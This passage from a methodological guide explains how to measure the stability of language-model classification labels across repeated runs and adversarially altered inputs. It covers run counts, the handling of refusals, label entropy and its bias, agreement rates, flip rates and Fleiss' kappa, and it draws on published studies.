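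Lowering the temperature to zero made no clear difference to consistency. In a subset of 400 students with five runs each, GPT's labels were inconsistent for 15.5% of students at temperature zero and 16.5% at 0.1. Most of the inconsistency came from borderline cases. The models gave a probability, and the researchers' software converted anything 0.5 or higher into a positive label. GPT's labels were inconsistent for all 47 students whose median probability was within 0.05 of that threshold, but for only 51 of the 1,497 whose median was at least 0.2 away.

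Gemini's median probability was never within 0.05 of the threshold, so part of its stability may come from the probabilities it tends to output. The two models also received different prompts, with two worked examples for GPT and four for Gemini, so the result doesn't show that Gemini is more stable in general. GPT's inconsistency lowered its accuracy only slightly. Taking the majority label of ten runs raised its macro-F1, an accuracy-like score that weights both classes equally, by about 0.005.

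### How many runs are enough

How to set up the repeated runs depends on whether the evaluator wants the model's usual label for an input, a measure of how stable that label is, or an average over the test set.

To test how well a few runs recover the usual label, Larsen drew small samples from Llama's runs and compared their majority label with that of the full set. At temperature zero, one run matched the five-run majority 98.7% of the time. At temperature 1, one run matched it 90.3% of the time and three runs 94.8%. With all temperatures pooled, one run matched the 20-run majority 92.5% of the time, three runs 95.1% and ten runs 97.8%. Larsen therefore recommends one run at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when pooling temperatures.

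These recommendations are probably too low, because the small samples come from the same runs that serve as the reference. At temperatures 0.7 and 1, Larsen found that more than 97% agreement required all five seeds, but those five seeds are also the reference, so using all of them guarantees full agreement. If a model gives one label 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, most runs will give the less common label in 32% of five-run samples. Five runs are enough when the model clearly favours one label, but they can easily mislead on the unstable inputs that this kind of test is meant to find.

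It takes more runs to show that a label is stable. Suppose a model gives the same label K times in a row. If the other labels together have a probability q on each run, the chance of seeing none of them is (1 − q)ᴷ. The largest q for which that chance is still at least 5% is

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/K).

If a model labels an attacked review "positive" in all of five runs, the probability that it would label the review "negative" on another run could still be as high as 45%. That bound falls to 26% after ten identical labels and 14% after 20, and it takes 59 to bring it below 5%. This matters because an attacker may ask again. In Larsen's data, among requests that a model had fully complied with at least once, the median number of attempts needed to get compliance was two.

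The formula assumes that the runs are independent. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, makes the same assumption when estimating failure rates from repeated prompts, and warns that shared server conditions can make these estimates look more certain than they are. At temperature zero, ten runs sent within a minute may provide little more information than one. Spreading them over several sessions should make them less dependent on each other.

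Estimating average disagreement over the test set takes fewer runs per input than measuring the stability of each input. If an evaluator runs each of 200 reviews twice and the labels differ on 40 of them, the estimated average disagreement is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 26%. But two runs can't show which reviews are unstable, so more runs are better when individual reviews matter. With a limited budget, an evaluator could reasonably run every review a moderate number of times, say ten, and then collect a new, larger set of runs for a group of reviews chosen in advance. Adding runs only to the reviews that already look unstable would bias the average unless the evaluator corrected for it.

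### Refusals and unreadable answers

Under attack, a model may refuse to answer or write output the parser can't read. In an earlier example, the choice of rule for handling such outputs changed accuracy from 88% to 75%, and it affects agreement at least as much. The table shows ten runs on a positive review under three rules. Each percentage is the share of counted runs that gave the most common label, which is one of several measures of agreement.

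| Ten runs | Unreadable answers dropped | Counted as a separate label | Counted as "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 positive, 1 negative, 3 unreadable | 86% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 negative, 5 unreadable | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 1 positive, 9 unreadable | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 unreadable | no value | 100% | 100% |

Dropping unreadable answers can make a model look perfectly stable when only one run is usable. Counting them as a separate label makes a model that never answers look just as stable. The last column penalizes unreadable answers by counting each as the wrong label, which can make a run with a wrong answer appear to agree with a run that gave no answer.

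Published studies handle unusable outputs differently. Larsen dropped responses that the judge gave no usable label, but these were fewer than 0.1% of the total, so the choice hardly mattered. Broadwater counts gibberish and unclassifiable responses as failures. Yang, Cao and colleagues gave unreadable outputs a penalty label and also marked a student as inconsistent if any of the ten runs was unreadable. Ten unreadable answers therefore count as inconsistent, although the separate-label rule would count them as complete agreement.

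The best treatment depends on why the answer is missing. A clear refusal is model behavior and should have its own label. A parse failure may only mean that the parser is too strict, so the evaluator should read a sample of the failures and fix the parser before computing anything, then rerun it on every clean and attacked output. The evaluator should report the number of remaining failures for each model and each version of the input, alongside the agreement figures with and without them. Even an ordinary change of prompt can alter that number considerably. In the depression-screening study, Gemini produced 140 unreadable outputs for 2,186 students with one prompt and four with another.

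The number of categories also matters. On average across Larsen's four models, 24.9% of requests received more than one label when partial compliance had its own category. The figure fell to 17.8% when partial compliance was merged with full compliance, and to 11.4% when it was merged with refusal. Evaluators should choose the categories before they see the results, since the choice can more than halve the apparent instability.

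Keeping the raw text of every run makes it possible to apply another rule later and to check that the parser gives identical texts identical labels. Two figures from Atil and colleagues fail this check. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on a task about humorous edits of film and band names, they report identical text on 97.2% of questions but identical answers on only 95.6%. If the parser treats identical texts alike, at least one of those figures must be wrong.

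## Computing the entropy of predicted labels

Shannon entropy measures the spread of a review's labels. It is zero when all the labels are the same and highest when every possible label is equally common.

### Ten runs worked by hand

Let p(c) be the share of runs that gave label c. The entropy is

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

summed over the labels, where a label that never appeared adds nothing. The term −log p(c) is large for rare labels and small for common ones, so H is the average surprise at seeing a label. With logarithms to base 2, ten runs on one review give:

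- split 10–0: 1 × 0 = 0 bits
- split 9–1: 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits
- split 5–5: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit

If one run gives a different label from the rest, the entropy rises almost halfway to its maximum. A 6–4 split has an entropy of 0.971 bits, nearly the maximum, so entropy separates perfect from nearly perfect stability much better than it separates a weak preference from none.

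Entropy depends only on the shares, so it stays the same if two labels swap shares. If a review gets nine "positive" labels out of ten before an attack and nine "negative" labels out of ten after it, its entropy is 0.469 bits both times. Entropy also doesn't reflect any order among the labels, so a model that alternates between refusal and full compliance scores the same as one that alternates between refusal and partial compliance.

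The base of the logarithm sets the unit of entropy. Base 2 gives bits and the natural logarithm gives nats, and one bit is 0.693 nats. Papers often omit the unit, which can mislead readers. Datta, Nandi and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Local Instability in Deep Neural Networks*, treat an entropy above 0.56 as high and explain that this corresponds to a 75–25 split, which is true in nats. A reader who assumed bits would infer a split of about 87–13.

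The maximum entropy is log K for K possible labels, which is 1 bit for two labels and 2 bits for four. Dividing by log K puts every task on a scale from 0 to 1, but the evaluator has to say what K counts. Suppose ten runs on a four-option question split 5–5 between A and B. The normalised entropy is 0.5 if K is the number of options, 1 if K is the number of labels that appeared, and about 0.3 if K is the number of runs. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), which measures how labels spread over paraphrases of a question, divides by log k, where k can differ between questions. The number of possible labels is usually the best choice, because it stays the same when an attack changes the answers. A separate label for refusals adds one to K.

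### Item entropy and pooled entropy

"Label entropy" can mean two quantities. Item entropy is the entropy of the labels one input receives across its runs, and an evaluator usually averages it over the test set. Pooled entropy is the entropy of all the predicted labels in the test set taken together. The table shows four ways a model could label 200 reviews in ten runs each, with all values in bits.

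| Labels over ten runs | Pooled entropy | Mean item entropy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Negative" every time on every review | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always "positive" on 100 reviews, always "negative" on the other 100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9–1 for "positive" on 100 reviews, 9–1 for "negative" on the other 100 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 5–5 on every review | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A perfectly repeatable classifier can have the same pooled entropy as a coin flip, and it has the same mean item entropy as a model that gives every review the same label.

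The last column is the mutual information between input and label, which measures how much knowing the review reduces uncertainty about the label. To derive it, let pᵢ(c) be the share of label c among the runs on review i, and let p̄(c) be the average of these shares over all n reviews. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one review's labels depart from the pooled ones:

Dᵢ = Σ pᵢ(c) log [pᵢ(c) / p̄(c)] = −Hᵢ − Σ pᵢ(c) log p̄(c).

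Averaging over the reviews turns pᵢ(c) in the last sum into p̄(c), and the sum with its minus sign becomes the pooled entropy. Rearranging gives

pooled entropy = mean item entropy + mean Dᵢ,

and mean Dᵢ is the mutual information. It is never negative, so pooled entropy is never below mean item entropy. High mutual information means that the labels depend strongly on the review, although they may still be wrong. A model that swapped "positive" and "negative" on every review would have the highest possible mutual information and 0% accuracy.

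The identity holds only if the pooled entropy includes every run and each review has the same number of runs. If every review splits 6–4 in favour of "positive", the mean item entropy is 0.971 bits, and so is the entropy of all 2,000 labels. An evaluator who pooled only the majority labels would get an entropy of zero, because all 200 are "positive".

The same calculation works within a single review. Suppose an evaluator runs four paraphrases of the review ten times each, and two are always labelled "positive" and two always "negative". The 40 labels have an entropy of 1 bit, but the average entropy within each paraphrase is zero, so all of the entropy comes from the wording. If each paraphrase instead splits 5–5, all of it comes from sampling. The evaluator can therefore measure perturbation stability and sampling stability separately, both in bits.

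Researchers who choose prompts have used both parts of the identity, sometimes in opposite directions. Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, wrote 20 prompt templates for each of eight datasets and picked the template with the highest mutual information, without using correct answers. For the largest model, this recovered 90% of the gap between the average template's accuracy and the best one's. The method worked less well on two tasks where nearly every template scored around chance. Mutual information may therefore no longer track accuracy after an attack has pushed accuracy to chance.

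Sorensen and colleagues prefer low mean item entropy because it indicates confident answers. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021) recommends high mean item entropy, on the grounds that a model that is overconfident on every input is probably misbehaving. *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared selection methods on 13 datasets. Choosing the prompt with the highest mean item entropy was not the best method on any of them. Choosing by pooled entropy did well when the correct labels were balanced, and mutual information did best when they were not.

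High pooled entropy is desirable only if the correct labels are varied, so evaluators should compare it with the entropy of the correct labels. The latter is 0.993 bits for a test set with 110 negative and 90 positive reviews, but only 0.469 bits if 90% of the reviews are negative. In the second case, a model with a pooled entropy of 1 bit gives far too many "positive" labels.

### Why few runs give too low a value

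Entropy computed from a few runs is too low on average. The extreme case is a single run, which always gives zero. With five runs, a model that is equally likely to answer "positive" or "negative" produces these results:

| Split of five runs | Probability | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 6.25% | 0 |
| 4–1 | 31.25% | 0.722 |
| 3–2 | 62.5% | 0.971 |

The average is 0.83 bits, although the true value is 1. With ten runs it is 0.92.

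Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, derive the size of this bias. The expected shortfall equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed shares p̂(c) and the true probabilities p(c). For a reasonably large number of runs N, that is approximately the sum over labels of the average squared error of p̂(c) divided by 2p(c). The average squared error is p(c)(1 − p(c))/N, so

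shortfall ≈ Σ (1 − p(c)) / 2N = (K − 1) / 2N nats.

For two labels and five runs this gives 0.1 nats, or 0.144 bits, slightly less than the actual shortfall of 0.168.

Testing more reviews doesn't remove the bias. Each review's item entropy is too low on average, so the mean is too low by the same amount whether it covers 200 reviews or 200,000. Pooled entropy has hardly any bias because it uses all the labels at once, so subtracting the mean item entropy from it overestimates the mutual information. A model that flips a coin on every review would appear to have about 0.17 bits of mutual information after five runs per review, even though its labels have nothing to do with the reviews. Arora and colleagues found a similarly inflated effect when they repeated a study of how nouns' grammatical gender relates to the adjectives used with them. A better estimator lowered the normalised mutual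 information from 20% to 11% in Italian and from 45% to 35% in Arabic.

The Miller–Madow correction adds the approximate bias back:

corrected H = H + (K − 1) / 2N nats.

Arora and colleagues take K to be the number of possible labels, whereas *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (2008) counts only the labels that appeared. The choice matters a good deal for stable reviews. Suppose a model gives one label 95% of the time and the other 5%, for a true entropy of 0.286 bits. All five runs agree 77% of the time, and the average uncorrected estimate is 0.17 bits. Counting the labels that appeared raises the average only to 0.20 bits, because the correction adds nothing to a unanimous result. Counting both possible labels raises it to 0.31 bits, but also assigns 0.144 bits to every review whose label never changes.

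The correction can also overshoot. It raises the entropy of a 3–2 split to 1.115 bits, above the 1-bit maximum for two labels. It removes only the largest part of the bias, as *Entropy estimates of small data sets* (2008) points out, and it needs many more runs than there are labels. An error bound for it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) assumes at least 15 samples per category, which would be 30 runs for two labels and 60 for four. The proof requires that many samples, but the correction can be useful with far fewer. In simulations by Arora and colleagues with five categories and ten samples, it had the smallest error of the estimators they compared. With two categories and ten samples, other estimators did better.

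The correction gives absurd results when used far outside its proper range. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applied it to sparse data from neural networks and got values as low as −3.2 bits for a quantity that cannot be negative. More elaborate corrections also failed on some of the same data, but without producing impossible values that would reveal the failure.

Comparing two entropies is safer than interpreting one, because some of the bias cancels. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) makes this argument for entropies computed from five completions at each step of a model's reasoning. The bias correction shifts every value, but it changes the difference between two steps only if the number of distinct answers changes. In an attack study, that number often changes. For example, a review may get one label in all its clean runs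 and two in its attacked runs. The bias is then larger under attack, so the measured rise in entropy is too small.

Measured entropy tends to rise with the number of runs, so every condition needs the same number, which the evaluator should report with the entropy. If one condition has 20 runs and another has ten, the evaluator can repeatedly draw ten of the 20 at random, compute the entropy of each draw, and average the results. Ten runs per review should be adequate for comparing models on two or three labels, but not for estimating the absolute entropy precisely.

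### What researchers have learned from label entropy

Datta and colleagues used item entropy to study what happens when a company retrains a classifier. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, 50 times on the same data with different random seeds and collected the 50 labels for each test input. One dataset contained requests to a voice assistant, sorted into 18 classes, and another contained requests with 150 possible intents. Each run here is a newly trained model, so the entropy measures the stability of training. It does not measure whether a single trained model gives the same label each time it is given the same input.

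The request "search for gluten free menus" belongs to the class "cooking". Of the 50 models, 28 labelled it "lists", 18 "takeaway", and one each "social", "music", "play" and "cooking". The entropy of these labels is 1.45 bits out of a possible 4.17. The probability that the models gave to the correct class had a standard deviation of only 0.06, so tracking that probability alone would have missed most of the switching between labels.

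Averaging many models' predictions and training a new model on the averages reduced total item entropy by 34.5% on the first dataset and 31.1% on the second, but raised accuracy only from 90.6% to 91.3% and from 95.1% to 95.4%. Datta and colleagues also found that recording a single model's predicted labels after every training step can substitute for training 50 models and takes less computation. The inputs whose labels kept changing during one training run were mostly the same ones whose labels differed between runs.

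In *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, Relins, Birks and Lloyd (2024) repeated the same prompt, which is closer to the design for attacked reviews. They asked three models whether short reports by Boston police officers showed signs of mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence or homelessness. Each model labelled every report ten times as positive, negative or inconclusive, so item entropy could range from 0 to 1.585 bits. Two people without special training also labelled 500 of the reports, and the researchers settled disagreements between the two.

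For every model and prompt, item entropy was lower when the model's majority label matched the human label. When all ten of GPT-4o's labels were negative, the human label was also negative at least 98.9% of the time. When all ten were positive, the human label agreed somewhat less often, in 91% of reports for homelessness and 90% for substance misuse.

The prompt strongly affected repeatability. Llama 8B gave ten negative labels for alcohol dependence to 12% of 4,000 reports with the instructions written for human coders, and to 90.5% with instructions tuned for the models. Much of that change came from a general shift towards negative labels, since the share of reports with a negative majority rose from 46% to 94%. Here the shift brought the labels closer to the human ones, but a model that stopped detecting anything would show the same fall in entropy.

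Reports with an "inconclusive" majority had the highest entropy in the study, partly because Relins and colleagues also assigned "inconclusive" whenever no label had a majority, as they acknowledge. They computed confidence intervals by resampling the reports 10,000 times to see how much the mean entropy varied. This accounts for the choice of reports but does not correct the bias from having only ten runs.

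High entropy may reflect an unclear text as much as an unreliable model. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models and three people label texts from 14 political science studies, and the models disagreed with each other most on the texts that also divided the people. This was disagreement between models, but repeated runs of one model could well show the same pattern. If an attack raises entropy, the evaluator should therefore have people read some of the altered reviews to check whether their meaning has become ambiguous, since varied labels may then be a sensible response.

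In *When Models Hesitate*, a paper from the 2026 ACL student workshop, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether entropy warns of error. They gave four models 130 prompts each: 50 school arithmetic problems, 50 multiple-choice questions and 30 instructions with a checkable condition, such as writing a sentence without digits. They drew five answers per prompt at temperature 0.7 and took the majority answer as the model's prediction.

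| Five answers | Prompt–model pairs | Wrong majority answers |
|---|---|---|
| All the same (entropy 0) | 421 | 40 (9.5%) |
| At least one different | 99 | 61 (61.6%) |

Disagreement between runs was a strong sign of error, but the runs agreed perfectly on 40 of the 101 errors, so no measure based on repeated answers could have detected those.

Arana and colleagues also report the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is chance. It was between 0.75 and 0.80 for three of the models and 0.64 for GPT-4o, which made so few errors that its interval, 0.51 to 0.77, nearly reaches chance. By type of task, the probability was 0.96 for the instructions, 0.68 for arithmetic and 0.66 for multiple choice. The figure for the instructions is not comparable with the others because the "label" there was whether the answer met the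 condition, so the entropy came from the same check that decided correctness. The multiple-choice result is modest, but it is the best guide for a classifier.

The study also shows how coarse entropy is with five runs. Five answers can't produce an entropy between 0 and 0.5004 nats, the value for a 4–1 split. If a system answers only when entropy is at or below a threshold, every threshold from 0 to 0.5 therefore selects the same prompts. The researchers took the identical coverage and accuracy at these thresholds as a sign that the exact choice hardly matters, but raising the threshold to 0.6 admitted the 4–1 splits and increased coverage from 81% to 94%. By the reported figures, the majority answer was wrong in roughly 54% of the 4–1 splits and 78% of the more divided cases, so the degree of disagreement provides some information beyond the fact that the answers differ.

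### Entropy from token probabilities and from meanings

When a model's token probabilities are available, an evaluator can compute entropy from a single query, which avoids the bias of estimating it from a small number of runs. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 and "negative" 0.3, the entropy is 0.881 bits. Sorensen and colleagues obtained label probabilities by adding up the probabilities of the tokens that could begin each answer and rescaling the totals to sum to one.

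The result can differ from the entropy of sampled labels for several reasons, including temperature. The 70–30 model has an entropy of 0.881 bits at temperature 1, 0.62 at temperature 0.5 and zero at temperature zero. For a model deployed at temperature zero, token probabilities can show a near-tie that repeated runs do not.

Rescaling can also hide refusals. If "positive" has a probability of 0.07, "negative" has 0.03, and the remaining 0.9 goes to words that begin a refusal, the rescaled values are again 0.7 and 0.3. Evaluators should therefore report how much probability fell outside the labels, especially when the model is under attack.

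If a model reasons before answering, token entropy can understate how much its label varies between runs. By the time the model writes the label, its reasoning may have made that label almost certain, so the token entropy is close to zero. In another run, different reasoning may make the opposite label just as certain, so measuring this variation requires repeated runs.

Semantic entropy is for free-text answers. Asked what a reviewer thought of a film, a model might write "She liked it" in one run and "Her opinion was favourable" in the next. Counting exact strings would treat these as different answers, even though they mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure uncertainty over meanings instead, to detect answers that are both arbitrary and wrong. The evaluator samples several answers,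 puts two in the same group if each implies the other, and computes the entropy of the groups. Another model usually judges whether one answer implies another, and if it separates answers that mean the same thing, the entropy is too high.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to calculate the entropy. One weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, and the other counts the answers with each meaning. On average the two gave similar results. Both tend to be too low with few samples, and the problem is worse than for fixed labels because nobody knows how many meanings the model could produce. The total probability of the meanings missing from a sample is commonly estimated as the share of answers whose meaning appeared only once, so three such answers out of ten give an estimate of 30%. McCabe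 and colleagues used a related estimate to correct the entropy calculated from ten answers, which brought it closer to a 100-answer reference for all five models on all four datasets.

For a classifier with fixed labels, the parser has already grouped the answers, so the counting version of semantic entropy is the same as item entropy. Arana and colleagues found almost no difference between their measure and semantic entropy, but they grouped the answers by exact match after tidying the format. Their comparison therefore shows little about semantic entropy on free text.

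The measures an evaluator can compute depend mostly on their access to the model. Sampled-label entropy needs only the model's answers and a budget for repeated runs, so it works with any service that allows sampling. The counting version of semantic entropy also needs a way to judge whether answers mean the same thing. Token entropy and the weighted version of semantic entropy need the model's probabilities. Evaluators can get these from models they run themselves, but McCabe and colleagues note that commercial services don't always provide them.

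## Computing agreement across runs

Papers use "consistency" for several different formulas, and the same set of labels can score 70% under one and 94% under another. To compare the formulas, suppose an evaluator has 200 clean film reviews and an attacked version of each, and runs a model ten times on every text. In the table, "9–1" means that nine runs gave the label the clean review usually gets and one run gave the other label.

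| Number of reviews | Ten clean runs | Ten attacked runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10–0 | 10–0 |
| 40 | 10–0 | 0–10 |
| 40 | 9–1 | 9–1 |
| 20 | 6–4 | 4–6 |

### All runs, pairs of runs and the commonest label

All-runs agreement is the share of inputs that get the same label in every run. For the clean reviews, it is 140 out of 200, or 70%. Atil and colleagues call it the total agreement rate and include the number of runs in the name. TARa@10 is the rate for parsed answers over ten runs, and TARr@10 is the rate for the raw text.

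The metric's name should include the number of runs because the agreement rate falls as runs are added. The chance that N independent runs all agree is Σ p(c)ᴺ, where p(c) is the probability of label c. For an input with a 90–10 split between two labels, all runs agree 59% of the time with five runs and 35% with ten.

The same problem arises with paraphrases. *Same Question, Different Answers* reports the share of questions whose paraphrases received at least two different labels, which is one minus all-runs agreement. When a single language model checked that the paraphrases kept their meaning, an average of 8.44 per question remained on one dataset. When a second model also had to approve them, as few as 4.37 remained. Having fewer paraphrases would by itself make a model look more stable under the stricter check. To compare the two checks, the researchers sensibly measured how often the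 label for the original wording differs from the majority label, which depends less on the number of paraphrases.

An evaluator with many runs can work out what fewer runs would have shown. If n_c of an input's N runs gave label c, the chance that k of those runs, picked at random, all agree is

A_k = Σ C(n_c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For the clean reviews, this gives 70% for all ten runs, 80% for five, 86% for three and 91% for two.

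The figure for two runs is called pairwise agreement, and its formula simplifies to

A₂ = Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / N(N − 1).

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, measure self-consistency by pairwise agreement. They had models translate each software requirement into a logical formula five times, then counted how many of the ten possible pairs of formulas matched.

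Pairwise agreement has the same expected value for any number of runs above one. A common alternative sums the squares of the observed shares, which in effect also compares each run with itself. For a 4–1 split, the squared shares sum to 0.68, but only 60% of pairs agree. A model that picks between two labels with equal probability has a true pairwise agreement of 50%, but with five runs the squared shares sum to 60% on average. The formula for pairwise disagreement in *Same Question, Different Answers* uses squared shares, so it makes models look slightly more stable than they are.

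A third measure is the most-common-label share, the largest n_c divided by N. It averages 94% for the clean reviews. *LUMOS* (2026) calls it "Decisional Consistency" and computes it from 11 answers to each question, one at temperature 0 and ten at temperature 1. Mixing temperatures makes the result harder to interpret, since it describes neither setting exactly. The most-common-label share is easy to explain, but with few runs it is too high on average, because one label will usually appear more often by chance. The coin-flipping model averages 69% with five runs and 62% with ten.

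*SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) calls pairwise agreement the "consistency rate". The framework tests models under changes not designed to cause errors: ten differently worded prompts, reordered answer options, and five random seeds at temperature 0.7. The printed formula counts every pair twice but divides by the number of distinct pairs, so perfect agreement would score 200%. The published rates stay below 100%, so the software presumably counts each pair once. When the options are reordered, an evaluator should compare the text of the chosen options rather than their letters, because a model that always picks the right answer will choose different letters as that answer moves.

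On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, the largest model, Llama-3.1 405B, had a consistency rate of 83.3% over the five seeds. All five answers matched on only 73.4% of the questions. These two figures imply that pairwise agreement was about 37% on the 26.6% of questions where the runs disagreed. Even a 3–2 split would give 40%, so the model must often have spread its answers over three or more options.

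High agreement doesn't imply high accuracy. Qwen-2 7B, the smallest model in the study, had low accuracy on MMLU-Pro but the highest consistency rate over the five seeds, 92.5%. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, warn that a model can also get high agreement by giving every input the same label, so they also report an accuracy-like score. When they tested a small Qwen model on whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, its pairwise agreement across prompt formats was 85%, but its average F1 score was only 11 out of 100.

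### Comparing clean labels with attacked ones

Like entropy, these three measures stay the same when two labels swap their shares of the runs. In the film review example, they have identical values for the clean and attacked reviews, although the attack reversed the usual label on 60 of the 200. The evaluator therefore also has to compare the labels between the clean and attacked versions.

The simplest comparison is the flip rate, the share of inputs whose label changes between the clean and the perturbed version. One minus the flip rate is the agreement between the versions. Ye, Ou and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Hidden Risks of LLMs*, call the flip rate the answer-changing rate:

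ACR = (number of inputs with f(x) ≠ f(x′)) / (number of inputs),

where f(x) is the label for the clean input and f(x′) the label for the altered one. Their description in words has it backwards, as the share of answers that stay the same, but their results follow the formula.

Ye and colleagues converted 12 datasets into 39,253 multiple-choice questions and altered words at random. Repeating some letters raised ChatGPT's error rate by only 4.4 points, from 40.19% to 44.59%, but changed 30.51% of its answers. At most about 17.5% of the questions can have gone from right to wrong, because with a net rise of 4.4 points, a higher share would put the total changes above 30.51%. The remaining changes went from wrong to right or from one wrong answer to another. On a different test, the much smaller OPT-1.3B got every question wrong before and after the alterations but never changed an answer,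 which gave it the best possible flip rate, 0%.

If the evaluator runs each version only once, the flip rate includes random variation. With several runs, the evaluator can compare the versions' majority labels, which gives a flip rate of 30% in the film review example. This method needs a rule for ties, and it treats a change from 6–4 to 4–6 the same as a change from 10–0 to 0–10.

Another option is to compare every clean run of a review with every attacked run. Let p(c) and q(c) be the shares of label c in the clean and attacked runs. The chance that a clean run and an attacked run differ is 1 − Σ p(c)q(c), which averages 28.8% over the 200 reviews. To remove the random variation, the evaluator subtracts the average disagreement within the two versions:

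shift = [1 − Σ p(c)q(c)] − ½[(1 − A₂ clean) + (1 − A₂ attacked)].

Disagreement within each version is 9.3%, so the shift is 19.5 points. If p and q were the true probabilities, the shift would equal ½ Σ (p(c) − q(c))², which is zero only when the two versions have the same label probabilities. A harmless edit therefore scores zero on average, even if the model is unstable. However, squaring makes moderate changes look small. A fall from 90% to 60% in the share of one label counts as only 9 points, so the shift should accompany the flip rate rather than replace it.

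### How agreement relates to entropy

With only two labels, entropy, the share of the more common label, and pairwise agreement all rank individual inputs in the same order of stability. Each depends only on that share. As it rises from 50% to 100%, entropy falls and both agreement measures rise.

Average entropy and average agreement over a test set can still rank two models differently. Suppose one model's ten runs split 9–1 on every review, while another's split 10–0 on 150 of 200 reviews and 5–5 on the other 50.

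| | 9–1 on every review | 10–0 on 150 reviews, 5–5 on 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest-label share | 90% | 87.5% |
| Pairwise agreement | 80% | 86% |
| All-runs agreement | 0% | 75% |
| Mean item entropy | 0.47 bits | 0.25 bits |

The share of runs giving the most common label is higher for the model with a little instability across all the reviews, but the other three measures rate the model whose instability is confined to a quarter of the reviews as more stable. A single stray label changes entropy and all-runs agreement a lot, but it lowers the most common label's share by only one run in ten. Because the choice of measure can change which model ranks as more stable, evaluators should choose it before seeing the results. It also helps to publish how many reviews had each split of labels.

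With three labels, entropy and the share of the most common label can rank even individual inputs in opposite orders. Suppose a model labels one review "positive", "negative" and "mixed" with probabilities 0.60, 0.40 and 0, and another with probabilities 0.65, 0.175 and 0.175. The first review has lower entropy (0.97 bits against 1.28) because its labels are confined to two classes, but its most common label also has a smaller share (60% against 65%). Pairwise agreement gives the same ranking as entropy here, at 52% for the first review and 48% for the second.

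Pairwise agreement doesn't determine entropy. *Bounds on general entropy measures* covers the highest and lowest entropy possible for a given sum of squared probabilities, and *Entropic uncertainty relations for multiple measurements assigned with biased weights* (2023) gives a formula for the lowest. If two runs agree half the time and there are three labels, the entropy can be as low as 1 bit, for probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, or as high as 1.25 bits, for 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

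Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, claim that consistency and entropy are "monotonically related", meaning that whenever one rises the other falls. They measure consistency as the share of five runs that give the most common label. With five runs, the claim is nearly true for a single question. A 3–2 split and a 3–1–1 split have the same consistency but different entropies (0.67 and 0.95 nats), but a split with higher consistency never has higher entropy. With six runs, the claim fails. A 4–1–1 split has higher consistency than a 3–3 split (67% against 50%) but also higher entropy (0.87 nats against 0.69). Even with five runs, averages of the two measures across questions can disagree, for the same reason as in the table above.

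The same study subtracts accuracy from consistency to detect models that keep giving the same wrong answer. When predicting which emoji belongs to a tweet, GPT-4o had a gap of 0.39 and DeepSeek-V3 had a gap of 0.53. The gap can't be negative, because the correct label can't appear more often than the most common label. Even random guessing produces a positive gap. Over five runs, the coin-flipping model has an average consistency of 0.69 and an accuracy of 0.50, for a gap of 0.19. Evaluators should therefore compare a model's gap with the gap for random guessing, using the same number of labels and runs.

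### Agreement expected by chance

Some agreement would occur even if a model ignored its input. Two random guesses match 50% of the time when there are two equally likely labels and 10% of the time when there are ten. A preference for one label raises agreement, so a model that answers "negative" in 90% of runs, regardless of the review, has a pairwise agreement of 82%.

Fleiss' kappa, a statistic designed for comparing human raters, corrects for this. Let P_o be the average pairwise agreement and p̄(c) the share of label c among all the labels in the test set. The agreement expected by chance is P_e = Σ p̄(c)², and

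κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than if every run drew its label at random from the pool. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) applies kappa to repeated runs of a model. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) also treats repeated runs as raters but uses Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. With thousands of labels, the two statistics are almost identical.

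Kappa reflects how much the labels depend on the review, as well as how repeatable they are. In the shared example, if the usual label is "positive" for half of the clean reviews in each group and "negative" for the other half, pairwise agreement is 91%, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is 0.81. If the usual label is "positive" for all 200, pairwise agreement is still 91%, but chance agreement rises to 89% and kappa falls to 0.17. The labels are just as repeatable, but they depend much less on which review the model is reading. Kappa is therefore similar to the mutual information in the previous section, but uses pairwise disagreement instead of entropy.

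This makes kappa useful for detecting an attack that pushes a model towards a single label. Kappa falls, while raw agreement may stay the same or rise. But a fall in kappa doesn't show that the labels have become less repeatable, since the change in label frequencies may be the cause.

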